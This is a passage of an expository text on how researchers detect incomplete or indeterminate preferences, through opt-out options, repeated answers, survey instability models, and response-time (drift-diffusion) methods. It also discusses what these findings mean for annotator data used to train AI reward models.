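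Students who could wait made more consistent choices than students who had to choose, but most of the difference disappears after a correction for skipped menus. Of the students who could wait, 71 percent never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 percent of those who had to choose. People who skip menus have fewer chances to contradict themselves, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the proportion of simulated random choosers who would have been perfectly consistent on the same menus. The corrected figures are 61 and 57 percent.

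Waiting also depends on personality. Students who put off a choice scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, so two patients with the same gap in their preferences may use the third box very differently. The option to wait seems to help people who find decisions hard. Among the most indecisive third of students, 47 percent were consistent when they had to choose and 78 percent when they could wait, while the least indecisive third were about equally consistent either way.

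Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects either commit to a gamble or a sum of money, each with a small bonus, or give up the bonus and choose between the two a week later. Someone who is indifferent and expects to remain so should take the bonus, so a decision to wait suggests that the subject's preferences do not settle the choice. But a subject might also wait because she expects to know her preferences better in a week.

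In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) allowed subjects to let a fair random device choose for them. In each of 21 decisions, subjects could bet €15 on an urn with a known mix of red and black balls or on an urn with an unknown mix. Across these decisions, the known urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while the unknown urn stayed the same. A subject with a single estimate for the unknown urn would be indifferent at most once, when the known odds matched her estimate. Yet 48 percent chose the random device at least twice. When a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, only 10 percent chose the device that often, so carelessness is not a good explanation.

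Cettolin and Riedl then raised the prize on the unknown urn to €20. Suppose a subject thinks her chance of winning with that urn is anywhere from 33 to 47 percent. With equal prizes, she cannot rank the urns when the known chance is 35, 40 or 45 percent. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the larger prize multiplies both ends of her range by 4/3, to about 44 and 63 percent. She should now use the random device when the known chance is 45, 50, 55 or 60 percent. As predicted, subjects chose the device significantly more often at 55 and 60 percent, but the samples were small, with 35 subjects for the lower prize and 38 for the higher one after exclusions.

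Some subjects may still have wanted the random pick for its own sake. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl tried to separate the two explanations with a further experiment that let subjects pay a small amount for the random pick. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of those who had repeatedly chosen to randomise were never willing to pay, as we would expect if they had no ranking. About a third were always willing, which suggests that they liked randomising. A detector that counts every coin toss as a missing preference would therefore be wrong about many of these people.

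Researchers can also ask people how sure they are. Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer (2015) gave subjects lists that compared a gamble with rising sums of money. For each sum, subjects said whether they were sure they preferred the gamble, sure they preferred the money, or unsure. The range of sums marked unsure indicates whether there is a gap in a subject's preferences and how wide it is. But subjects were paid based only on a best estimate within the range, so they lost nothing by carelessly reporting too wide a range. The range could also reflect uncertainty about a preference rather than the lack of one. And a missing preference does not always produce low confidence, since a patient may be quite certain that her values favour neither care plan.

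The proportion of people who opted out varied a great deal between designs.

| Experiment | Way of opting out | Subjects who used it | Another reason to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Saying "I don't know" | 39% at least once | Missing information |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Paying to wait | 35% at least once | Indecisive personality |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Using a random device | 48% at least twice | Liking for randomness |
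| Gerasimou | Choosing every item on a menu | 71% at least once | Indifference |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Saying "unsure" | 87% at least once | Not knowing one's own preference |

These figures come from different tasks with different options, so they do not estimate a single underlying rate. Gerasimou's subjects, for example, chose both items on 16 percent of two-item menus, but they had no separate way to say that they could not rank the items. Cettolin and Riedl labelled the option to use the random device "I am indifferent between the two urns", which an honest subject with no ranking might refuse to tick. A form meant to detect missing preferences should offer separate answers for being indifferent and for being unable to rank the options.

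### Why people decline to choose

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) compared several explanations for indecision. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and described each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group had to pick a patient, while another could also choose to flip a coin.

In a pilot study with 15 questions, the group that had to choose a patient gave 83 percent of their votes to whichever patient was more popular. The other group could also choose a coin toss, and did so in 275 of 930 answers. If we discard these answers, the more popular patients get 89 percent of the votes, and if we count each coin toss as half a vote for each patient, they get 77 percent. Neither method gives the 83 percent from the forced choice. If the two groups had similar views, about 71 percent of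 the coin tosses would have gone to the more popular patient in a forced choice. Many of the people who chose the coin therefore probably leaned toward one patient, which we would not expect if they were indifferent.

McElfresh and colleagues also report that when the only difference between two patients is that one has three drinks a week and the other has four, people who have to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker. When people can flip a coin instead, most do. They may think that one drink a week is too small a difference to decide who gets a kidney. If so, they have a settled preference for a lottery, and flagging their answer as indeterminate would be a mistake.

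In the main study, each participant answered 40 questions. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. The models give a score S₁ to picking the first patient, S₂ to picking the second and S₀ to flipping the coin. The chance of a coin toss is then

P(coin) = exp(S₀) / [exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)].

In one model, S₁ is the first patient's utility minus the second's, S₂ is the reverse, and S₀ is a fixed threshold. This model predicts that people choose the coin mostly when the patients' utilities are close. The other models use different scores. The table shows the number of participants whose held-out answers each model predicted best, out of the 106 who chose the coin at least once.

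| Model | When people choose the coin | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients' utilities are close | 29 |
| Large difference | The patients' utilities are far apart | 11 |
| Both undesirable | Both utilities are low | 8 |
| Both desirable | Both utilities are high | 22 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |
| Neural network | No stated reason | 30 |
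| Standard choice model or random answers | No stated reason | 6 |

No single explanation fits everyone. The neural network ranked first slightly more often than the small-difference model, but its typical predictions were the worst, probably because 20 answers are too few to train it on. Among the models that give a reason, the small-difference model did best, which suggests that people often chose the coin toss because they saw little difference between the patients. The model in which people flip a coin when both patients seem deserving also did well. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people sometimes randomise to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps to avoid responsibility for it. Someone who randomises for these reasons can still have a preference about who should get the kidney.

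The failure of the conflict model need not count against indeterminate preferences, because this model is much stricter than the unanimity rule. It predicts that people will opt out unless one option is better on every feature, which amounts to allowing every possible weight. The patient whose weight on health ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 prefers plan A to plan C, which scored (4, 5). But because C is better for autonomy, the conflict model wrongly predicts that she will tend to opt out. The small-difference model may fit her better, since she leaves plans unranked when their average values are close. To identify people like her, researchers could test whether the threshold for opting out rises as the options become less alike.

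A hospital could reduce false alarms by offering several boxes, such as "I need more information", "both are equally good for me", "I would rather someone else decided" and "I understand both but cannot rank them". It could then offer patients who tick the last box a slightly better version of one option. The same distinctions would matter to a developer training an AI model on "cannot compare" labels, because a label that mixes all four reasons would teach the model to predict when people opt out, whatever their reason.

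### Gaps that people do not report

Better answer options will not help someone who does not realise that she has no preference. She may follow a simple rule, such as taking the gamble with the higher minimum payoff, and mistake the result for a preference. People also answer survey questions about matters on which they have no view. Of Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects who never said "I don't know", 91 percent said that they had always preferred one of the gambles.

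The forced version of the experiment gives some reason to doubt this. When subjects had ranked one gamble higher in the free version, they picked the other one in the forced version 14 percent of the time, and 95 percent of subjects did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reflect gaps that subjects were unaware of. If we count the subjects who reversed a choice along with those who said "I don't know", 98 percent had incomplete preferences.

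But decision noise could produce the same figure. The average subject ranked one gamble higher in about 45 comparisons between different gambles. If each of these answers had an independent 14 percent chance of reversing, the chance of no reversals would be 0.86⁴⁵, or about 0.1 percent, so almost everyone would reverse at least one choice even with complete preferences. Subjects clearly made some mistakes, because when one gamble paid more whatever the word was, they ranked it higher only 89 percent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot separate random choice from incompleteness with their data.

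Their better evidence is that the more often subjects reversed their choice on a comparison, the more often other subjects said they could not rank it. The correlation was about 0.8 for both reference gambles. This makes it unlikely that the reversals were only lapses of attention, which should affect all comparisons about equally. Close calls could still explain the correlation, since noise reverses them most easily and people are least sure about them.

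## Inconsistent answers from one person

Asking people the same question twice can reveal gaps in their preferences that they do not report. If a patient picks plan A on Monday and plan B on Thursday, a system that learned only from Monday's answer would treat her preference as more settled than it is. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) sets out three conditions for interpreting such a switch. First, nothing relevant can change between the two occasions, since a patient who has just read about a side effect has a good reason to answer differently. Second, she must not remember the first question, or she may repeat her answer to seem consistent. Third, people who drop out before the second question must be just as consistent as those who stay.

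When a question is asked twice, a long gap makes it easier to forget the question but allows more time for things to change. Jenke and King therefore repeat a two-choice question within the same survey, with several similar questions in between. None of the 9,472 respondents in an earlier experiment of this kind mentioned seeing a repeated question. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of people switched their answer, compared with the 50 percent we would expect if everyone tossed a coin. The rate seems to have changed little over time. In a 1948 American election study, between 11 and 33 percent of voters switched, depending on the assumptions made about those who dropped out.

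### Non-attitudes or measurement error

Political scientists have argued about what these switches mean since 1964, when Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Converse thought many people have no real opinion on major political issues but politely pick an answer anyway, almost at random. He called these answers non-attitudes.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives a typical example of this inconsistency. In January and again in June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans whether their country should try hard to get along with Russia, and whether the government should cut services to save money. On each question, about half gave the same answer both times, counting "middle" and "unsure" as answers. About 30 percent would have done so by chance. But only 10 to 13 percent switched from one side of the issue to the other.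 Most of the others who changed their answers moved into or out of the "middle" or "unsure" categories.

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied that even people with stable attitudes would give inconsistent answers to vague questions. Someone with a fixed view of Russia may not know whether "getting along" includes selling it grain, or whether her view is a 3 or a 4 on a seven-point scale. Achen estimated this measurement error and concluded that it explained nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study.

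Both accounts can fit the same switching rate. Suppose 23 percent of people change their answer when asked the same two-option question again. On Achen's account, everyone may have a stable attitude and misreport it 13 percent of the time. On Converse's account, 46 percent may choose at random each time, with equal odds, while the other 54 percent never switch. The table shows how many people would give the same answer every time if researchers kept asking.

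| Number of times asked | Everyone misreports 13% of the time | 46% toss a coin, 54% never switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 4 | 57% | 60% |
| 10 | 24% | 54% |

The figures are still identical after three answers, and Converse's main panel interviewed people only three times. Longer gaps between interviews do not help much either. They can reveal real changes of opinion, which accumulate over time, but random error and coin-tossing each produce as much switching after a month as after a year. Zaller and Feldman report that almost all the instability in panels with three to five interviews looks random. Real change is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this finding does not show whether Converse or Achen is right.

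### Mixed considerations

Zaller and Feldman find both accounts inadequate. Converse later accepted that attitudes can be more or less "crystallized", but nobody had found a way to measure crystallization except by the stability it was supposed to explain. Measurement error makes up half or more of the variation in answers to a typical question, but without an explanation of its source, the term is just another name for unexplained variation.

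John Zaller and Stanley Feldman's "A Simple Theory of the Survey Response" proposes that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues, where a consideration is any reason to favour one side. When asked a question, people recall a sample of these reasons, especially ones that recent events or the survey itself have brought to mind, and base their answer on them. One example in the paper is Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that most of the rich did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. He went back and forth because he could not decide how much weight to give productivity.

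Sartori clearly has opinions, so his answers are not non-attitudes. He resembles the patient with no settled trade-off between health and autonomy. But a person with a determinate preference can also give inconsistent answers if she recalls only some of her reasons each time. Suppose a patient has six equally important reasons to choose plan A and four to choose plan B. If she recalls one reason at random each time, she picks A 60 percent of the time, and two of her answers differ 48 percent of the time. If she recalls three and follows the majority, she picks A 67 percent of the time, and two of her answers differ 44 percent of the time. If she recalls all ten, she always picks A.

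Listing all her reasons would stop this patient from switching answers. It might not help Sartori, because his reasons have no fixed weights. A tester could therefore ask people to write down everything that matters to them before they answer again. If they kept switching, that would be better evidence of indeterminacy, although a person who stops switching may have formed her preference while writing the list.

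Jenke and King doubt all three explanations. They rewrote four questions from a long-running American election survey to meet current standards. Switching rose slightly on two questions and fell slightly on the other two, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Switching also didn't fall when they put the same question before both repeats, which should bring similar considerations to mind each time. They attribute much of the instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that people's answers are partly random even when they have real preferences and the question is good.

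These tests make unclear wording a less likely cause, but they are weaker evidence against Zaller and Feldman's explanation, since one shared question controls only a little of what a person happens to think about. Jenke and King also reject non-attitudes as the main cause because decades of research suggest that ordinary people have real preferences on many topics and rarely change them without a reason. This is a good argument against the claim that people have no views, but it does not show whether someone's views are precise enough to settle a particular trade-off.

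### The true-and-error model

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error model is meant to separate mistakes from changes of preference by comparing a person's answers to the same question within and between sessions. Participants attend several sessions and face each choice twice per session, with other questions in between. The model assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within a session but may change between sessions, so any reversal within a session counts as an error (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012, *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*).

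Suppose she misreports her preference with probability e, independently each time. Two answers in the same session differ when exactly one of them is an error, which happens at the rate

W = 2e(1 − e).

If e is 0.1, then W is 18 percent.

Now let c be the chance that her true preference differs between two sessions. If it stays the same, her answers differ at the rate W. If it changes, they differ when both are correct or both are errors, which happens at the rate 1 − W. The switching rate between sessions is therefore

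B = (1 − c)W + c(1 − W).

If c is 25 percent, B is 0.75 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.82, or 34 percent. An analyst who observes 18 percent switching within sessions and 34 percent between them can work backwards:

c = (B − W)/(1 − 2W) = 0.16/0.64 = 0.25.

Birnbaum (2013) argues that a model that lets true preferences change between sessions can be tested, contrary to critics' claims. For example, the model predicts that within a session, people should answer A and then B as often as B and then A. Its predictions also differ from those of a model in which every answer is an independent draw. Suppose a person truly prefers A in half of her sessions and B in the other half, and her error rate e is 0.1. She should answer A twice in 41 percent of sessions, B twice in 41 percent, and once each in 18 percent. If each answer were an independent coin toss, she would give one of each in 50 percent of sessions.

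The model therefore improves on a simple choice rate, which would be 50 percent in both cases. But neither e nor c measures indeterminacy, as we can see by applying the formulas to several versions of the patient's choice between the care plans.

| Patient | Switching within a session | Switching between sessions | Estimated error rate e | Estimated chance of change c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference, 10% errors | 18% | 18% | 0.1 | 0 |
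| Changing preference, 10% errors | 18% | 34% | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Indifferent, tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | No estimate |
| Indeterminate, draws a new weight for each answer | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | No estimate |
| Indeterminate, draws one weight for the whole session | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Indeterminate, always repeats her first answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last three patients have the same preferences, with a weight on health anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The model treats the first as extremely error-prone, the second as someone who often changes her mind, and the third as perfectly consistent. When W is 50 percent, the formula for c divides by zero, because the answers contain no information about any underlying preference.

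A patient whose preferences don't settle the choice could also give answers that disagree exactly 18 percent of the time within a session and 34 percent between sessions. Suppose her mood on the day favours one plan, she follows it 90 percent of the time, and the favoured plan differs in a quarter of all pairs of sessions. The calculation is the same as before, with her mood in place of a true preference. The model shows that something stays fixed during a session, but not whether it is her overall judgement of the plans or only the concern that is strongest that day.

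### Repeated moral judgments

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, six comparisons appeared twice in each session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The 52 participants in the analysis gave their own usual answer more than 99 percent of the time on three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three contested ones. Someone who gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time will contradict herself in about 24 percent of pairs of answers, which is close to Jenke and King's rate.

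Accidental choices probably explain little of this inconsistency. Participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back to change their answer less than 2 percent of the time. The amount of information does not seem to explain it either, because the patients also differed on all five features in one of the comparisons that people answered consistently. Participants were least consistent when a model fitted to their answers gave the two patients similar scores. On the contested comparisons, the gap in scores correlated with consistency at 0.43.

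This pattern fits random variation in close decisions, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that participants could also be indifferent between patients with similar scores. Indeterminate preferences would produce the pattern too, and Nielsen and Rigotti also found most reversals in comparisons where other people said they could not rank the options.

Participants differed widely in how consistently they answered. On each contested comparison, 15 to 23 people always chose the same patient, while three or four chose their usual patient less than 60 percent of the time. If everyone had departed from their usual answer 14 percent of the time, only about 22 percent would have been perfectly consistent over ten answers, and 5 percent over twenty. The actual share was roughly 30 to 40 percent, so a single error rate for everyone does not fit the data. Many participants were 70 to 90 percent consistent,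 so they also cannot be divided into people who always answer the same way and people who choose at random.

Boerstler and colleagues do not report switching within and between sessions separately, so we cannot put their figures into Birnbaum's formulas. They instead looked for changes in priorities by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80 percent of possible comparisons, on average, while models of different people agreed on 73 percent. For simulated participants who followed fixed rules without error, agreement between sessions was 89 percent. Boerstler and colleagues take the drop from 89 to 80 percent as evidence that people changed how they decided. But random errors around fixed priorities would also make the fitted models differ, so a fairer control would have simulated such errors.

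*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind, followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more evenly divided. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, and sorted people by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median.

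Most people were either stable on both measures (147) or unstable on both (153). Another 55 had unstable answers but fairly stable models. We would expect this pattern from people who have fixed priorities and make random errors, but also from the indeterminate patient who draws a new weight for each answer, because her weights average about 0.5 in every session. A stable model therefore doesn't prove that someone has settled her priorities.

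People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taking a shortcut. A system should follow the later answers in the first case and perhaps the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from repeated choices alone why an individual changed, and need to collect people's reasons too.

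### Repeated ratings of AI replies

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the debate about non-attitudes to the data that developers use to train AI models. They sort annotators' responses into four categories:

- A non-attitude comes from someone with no real preference who answers because the task requires it. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator assembles on the spot from whatever stands out. It carries some information, but developers should interpret it with caution and improve the question.
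- A measurement artifact reflects a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a reply that the annotator did not read. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may not be fully formed. Developers can train on it.

Indeterminate preference has no category of its own. The patient with the two care plans has real values, so her answer doesn't count as a non-attitude. If she picks a plan based on whatever is on her mind, her answer is a constructed preference. But that category also includes the answers of people who could have reached a determinate preference by thinking for longer, and the advice to improve the question would help only them.

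Ghafouri and colleagues tested the scheme on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated replies from AI models on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and in 136 of these (20 percent) the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They then kept only the 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical, and sorted these by hand.

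| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but not fully formed | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

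The 57 percent figure covers only cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the answers were inconsistent. As they acknowledge, it does not estimate how common non-attitudes are among people who answer consistently. Someone with no view can also give the same score twice out of habit.

Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the cases partly by content, asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the item. They classified as non-attitudes all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, and seven of the eight factual cases, but none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative tasks. Some association between content and category was bound to appear because they used content to assign the categories, though they count the strong association as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable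 constructed preference can produce identical scores, and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. The share of cases in each category is therefore an informed interpretation of 44 cases, not an independent measurement of what the annotators had in mind.

Even the varying scores for the greeting have other explanations. A person may think each time that the reply is adequate but have no fixed idea of whether "adequate" means 50 or 100, the kind of vagueness Achen described. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way, though she may have misread the scale. Ratings of a single reply are also weak evidence of whether she can rank two replies. If she gives every reply 20 points more on a good day, all her scores change but her rankings stay the same. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison itself to find out whether it is unsettled.

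Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation for annotators' inconsistency. If inattention were the cause, clearer tasks and stricter screening should remove most of the inconsistency, but they say it persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer unambiguous items consistently. They also found that it varies with the type of content and, when they compared scores for reworded prompts, with wording.

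The first part of this reply shows that the problem is not limited to a few careless people. But an annotator who passes an attention check can still lose interest later, and people are probably least attentive when rating a routine greeting, so we would expect inattention to produce the link with content too. The kidney studies are better evidence that inattention is not the whole explanation, because participants contradicted themselves on contested comparisons while remaining almost perfectly consistent on easy ones in the same sessions.

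### Asking about the contradiction

Dropping inconsistent annotators from a dataset would remove some careless answers, but it could also remove the people most likely to reveal that a question has no settled answer, and it can change the result. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied within a topic, compared with random selections of that person's scores. The more consistent half of annotators rated the prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Some of the people with varied scores may have drawn finer distinctions between prompts on the same topic.

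A hospital could show a patient both of her conflicting answers and ask her to explain the difference. If she made a mistake, she should be able to say which answer was wrong. If she changed her mind, she should stand by the later answer and perhaps give a reason. If she is indifferent, she should be happy to choose whichever option has a small advantage. If her preference is indeterminate, she may say that both answers still seem reasonable and that neither corrects the other. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people who weigh many features in each decision. The hospital would have to let the patient keep both answers, since many people will disown one just to seem consistent.

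## Slow answers

Inconsistency appears only when someone answers a question more than once, but a computer can time a single answer. If a patient ticks most boxes on a form within five seconds and then spends a minute on the care plans, she may be unable to rank them. She may also be indifferent, have a slight preference that takes a while to work out, or be reading the small print.

### The drift-diffusion model

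Psychologists usually explain response times with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person deciding between plans A and B keeps a running total of the evidence, which starts at zero. Evidence for A raises the total and evidence for B lowers it. The total moves at an average rate v, called the drift, which is larger the more she prefers A and negative if she prefers B. Random fluctuations of size s also push the total up and down. She chooses A when the total reaches a threshold a, and B when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a higher threshold, so she needs more evidence before she answers.

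The model gives both the probability of choosing A and the average time a choice takes:

P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2va/s²)]

mean time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and nearly equals its input near zero, so the mean time approaches a²/s² as the drift approaches zero. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if we ignore the times. The table sets a and s to 1, with time in arbitrary units.

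| Preference for A | Drift v | Chance of choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Slight | 0.1 | 55% | 0.997 |
| None | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |

A slow answer is therefore a sign of a close call, but response times are a poor way to tell a slight preference from indifference. When the drift v is small, the choice rate differs from 50 percent by an amount proportional to v, while the mean response time falls by an amount proportional only to v². To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the slight preference from indifference at the 5 percent level, a tester would need about 790 answers using only the choices, or about 475,000 using only the times.

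Caution also slows people down. A patient with a clear preference (v = 1) and a threshold of 2 chooses A 98 percent of the time but takes 1.93 units of time on average, almost twice as long as an indifferent patient with a threshold of 1. A slow answer therefore suggests a close call only when compared with other answers the same person gave with the same care.

### What times reveal about noisy choices

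Response times are more useful when combined with choices. A patient who picks plan A more often may still prefer plan B on average, if B seems much better to her whenever she picks it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can rule this out, if people choose faster when one option seems better by a wider margin. If B sometimes seemed much better to her, some of her choices of B would be very quick.

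Let p be the probability that she picks A, F_A(t) the share of her A choices that she makes within t seconds, and F_B(t) the same share for B. Her answers reveal that A is at least as good for her as B if

(1 − p) × F_B(t) ≤ p × F_A(t) for every t.

The condition holds if she has chosen A at least as often as B within every time limit. If she has also chosen A more often than B within some limit, she strictly prefers A. Suppose she picks A in 60 of 100 answers. If 20 of her choices of A and 10 of her choices of B took less than five seconds, A is ahead at that limit, and the condition holds if A is also ahead at every other limit. If instead 5 of her choices of A and 15 of her choices of B took less than five seconds, the condition would fail, and her 60 choices of A would not be enough to show that she prefers it.

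We can apply the condition to the person who took a sure payment over a gamble 60 percent of the time, although the gamble had the higher average utility. About half of her choices of the gamble would be faster than her fastest choice of the sure payment. The condition fails for the sure payment because of these quick choices, and for the gamble because she chose it less often. The analyst draws no conclusion, which is better than reaching the wrong one by assuming symmetric noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their condition always finds the correct preference when the noise really is symmetric or when a drift-diffusion process produces the answers.

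However, the proof assumes there is a preference to find. Every model it covers gives each option a fixed utility, and response times only help establish which utility is higher. If a person picks both options equally often and equally fast, the condition holds in both directions, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call a revealed indifference. The patient who draws a new weight between 0.4 and 0.6 for each answer would produce this pattern, since B is ahead as often and by as much as A. If the condition fails in both directions, the analyst doesn't know how she ranks the plans, but this isn't evidence that she lacks a ranking.

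More unusual response times could not reveal a gap in the patient's preferences either. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, for a single pair of options, some model with fixed utilities fits any pattern of choices and response times. So a hospital that asked only about the two care plans could never refute the assumption that the patient prefers one or is indifferent, however many answers it timed.

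### Slow conflict or a quick pick

The drift-diffusion model does not predict how fast a patient will make an indeterminate choice, because that depends on what she does when her values do not settle it. The table assumes that the drift equals the difference in value between the plans and that s is 1.

| What the patient does | Threshold | Chance of choosing A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a weight from 0.4 to 0.6 for each answer | 1 | 50% | 0.94 |
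| Goes back and forth, with no drift overall | 1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Goes back and forth and demands more evidence | 2 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Soon gives up and picks | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |

The indifferent patient with a threshold of 1 has a mean time of 1.0, so someone with indeterminate preferences could be much slower, much faster or about the same. Timing may not improve the small-improvement test either, because raising plan A's health score by 2 reduces the mean time to about 0.76 for both the indifferent patient and the one who draws weights.

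McElfresh and colleagues allow for two reactions in their model of people who are undecided but have to choose. Some keep reconsidering until they lean towards one option, which should be slow, and others pick at random straight away. The researchers did not time their participants, but other experiments provide evidence of both slow and fast choices.

Close decisions tend to be slow. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, examined choices about risky gambles, delayed payments and sharing money. From each subject's choices, they estimated traits such as patience and worked out which questions should leave her indifferent. In all their datasets, response times peaked at these questions. Subjects were also more likely to reverse a slow choice when they faced the same question again. But the estimates assume complete preferences. If a subject could not rank the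 options over a range of questions, her estimated point of indifference would probably fall somewhere inside that range, and she might be slow there because she could not rank the options rather than because she was indifferent.

In the larger kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants took 8.8 to 9.8 seconds on average on the three contested comparisons and 7.5 to 7.8 seconds on the three easy ones. This difference of about two seconds is small compared with the standard deviation for each comparison, which was between 7.5 and 10.2 seconds. Some of that variation comes from differences between people, but a detector that had only one response time from each person could not tell the contested comparisons from the easy ones with any confidence.

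People who answer slowly also tend to be less consistent. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.41 between subjects' average response times and a measure of their inconsistency, and offers two explanations. Some subjects may have had no stable preference or clear rule, and extra thought did not help them find one. Or some people may be prone to second thoughts, which make them both slow and likely to reverse their choices. If the second explanation is right, their slowness is better evidence about their temperament than about any particular decision.

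The best evidence that arbitrary choices are fast comes from *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019), a study of brain activity in which 18 people saw pairs of non-profit organisations. In some rounds, participants chose which organisation would receive $1,000. In others, both received $500 whichever key the participant pressed. Choices with consequences took 2.33 seconds on average, and arbitrary ones took 0.99 seconds. Participants took longer over choices with consequences when they had earlier rated the two organisations similarly (2.52 seconds, compared with 2.13 when the ratings differed more), but arbitrary choices took about the same time in both cases (1.00 and 0.98 seconds).

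Arbitrary choices matched participants' earlier ratings only 52 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for choices with consequences. Yet in the easy pairs, participants had rated one organisation well above the other. They had a preference but no reason to act on it, so quick and apparently random answers do not show that a preference is missing. The patient's choice, however, has consequences. She may think for a long time before she accepts that her values do not settle it, and then pick quickly if asked again.

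Rubinstein (2007), in *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, also associates quick answers with arbitrary picking. In one game, two players each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, but if the amounts differ, $5 passes from the player who named more to the one who named less. People who chose between $295 and $299, probably to undercut an opponent who said $300, took a median of 96 seconds in one group and 118 in another. Those who chose between $181 and $294 took 70 and 79 seconds, and Rubinstein suggests that they more or less picked a number at random. But he partly relied on response times to decide which answers were arbitrary, so this result is weak evidence that arbitrary answers are fast.

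### Response times in preference learning

Researchers have recently started to use response times to train reward models, mostly to measure the strength of a preference, which a single choice does not show. The two formulas of the drift-diffusion model suggest how this could work. The chance of choosing A minus the chance of choosing B, divided by the mean time, is exactly v/a. For the slight preference in the first table, this is (0.55 − 0.45)/0.997, or 0.1. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) combines choices with response times so that a model can adapt to people whose priorities it did not encounter in training. It argues that this is not possible in general from choices alone.

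Echenique and colleagues use response times to estimate the average preference of a group. Suppose six annotators slightly prefer one reply and four strongly prefer the other. A standard reward model trained on their choices may score the first reply higher even if the second has higher average utility. The response-time method gives more weight to very fast choices, which are more likely to come from people with strong preferences. It works even if each annotator is anonymous and answers only once, but it assumes that everyone has the same threshold. In simulations and on a dataset of choices between earlier and later payments, its estimates came close to those of a method that was given the threshold in advance. Estimates based only on choices had an error that more data did not remove.

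None of this detects indeterminacy, because the ratio v/a is zero for anyone who picks both options equally often, whether she takes a second or an hour. A method of this kind would treat the patient with no ranking as indifferent. If she answered only once and happened to pick plan A quickly, it could count her as strongly preferring A.

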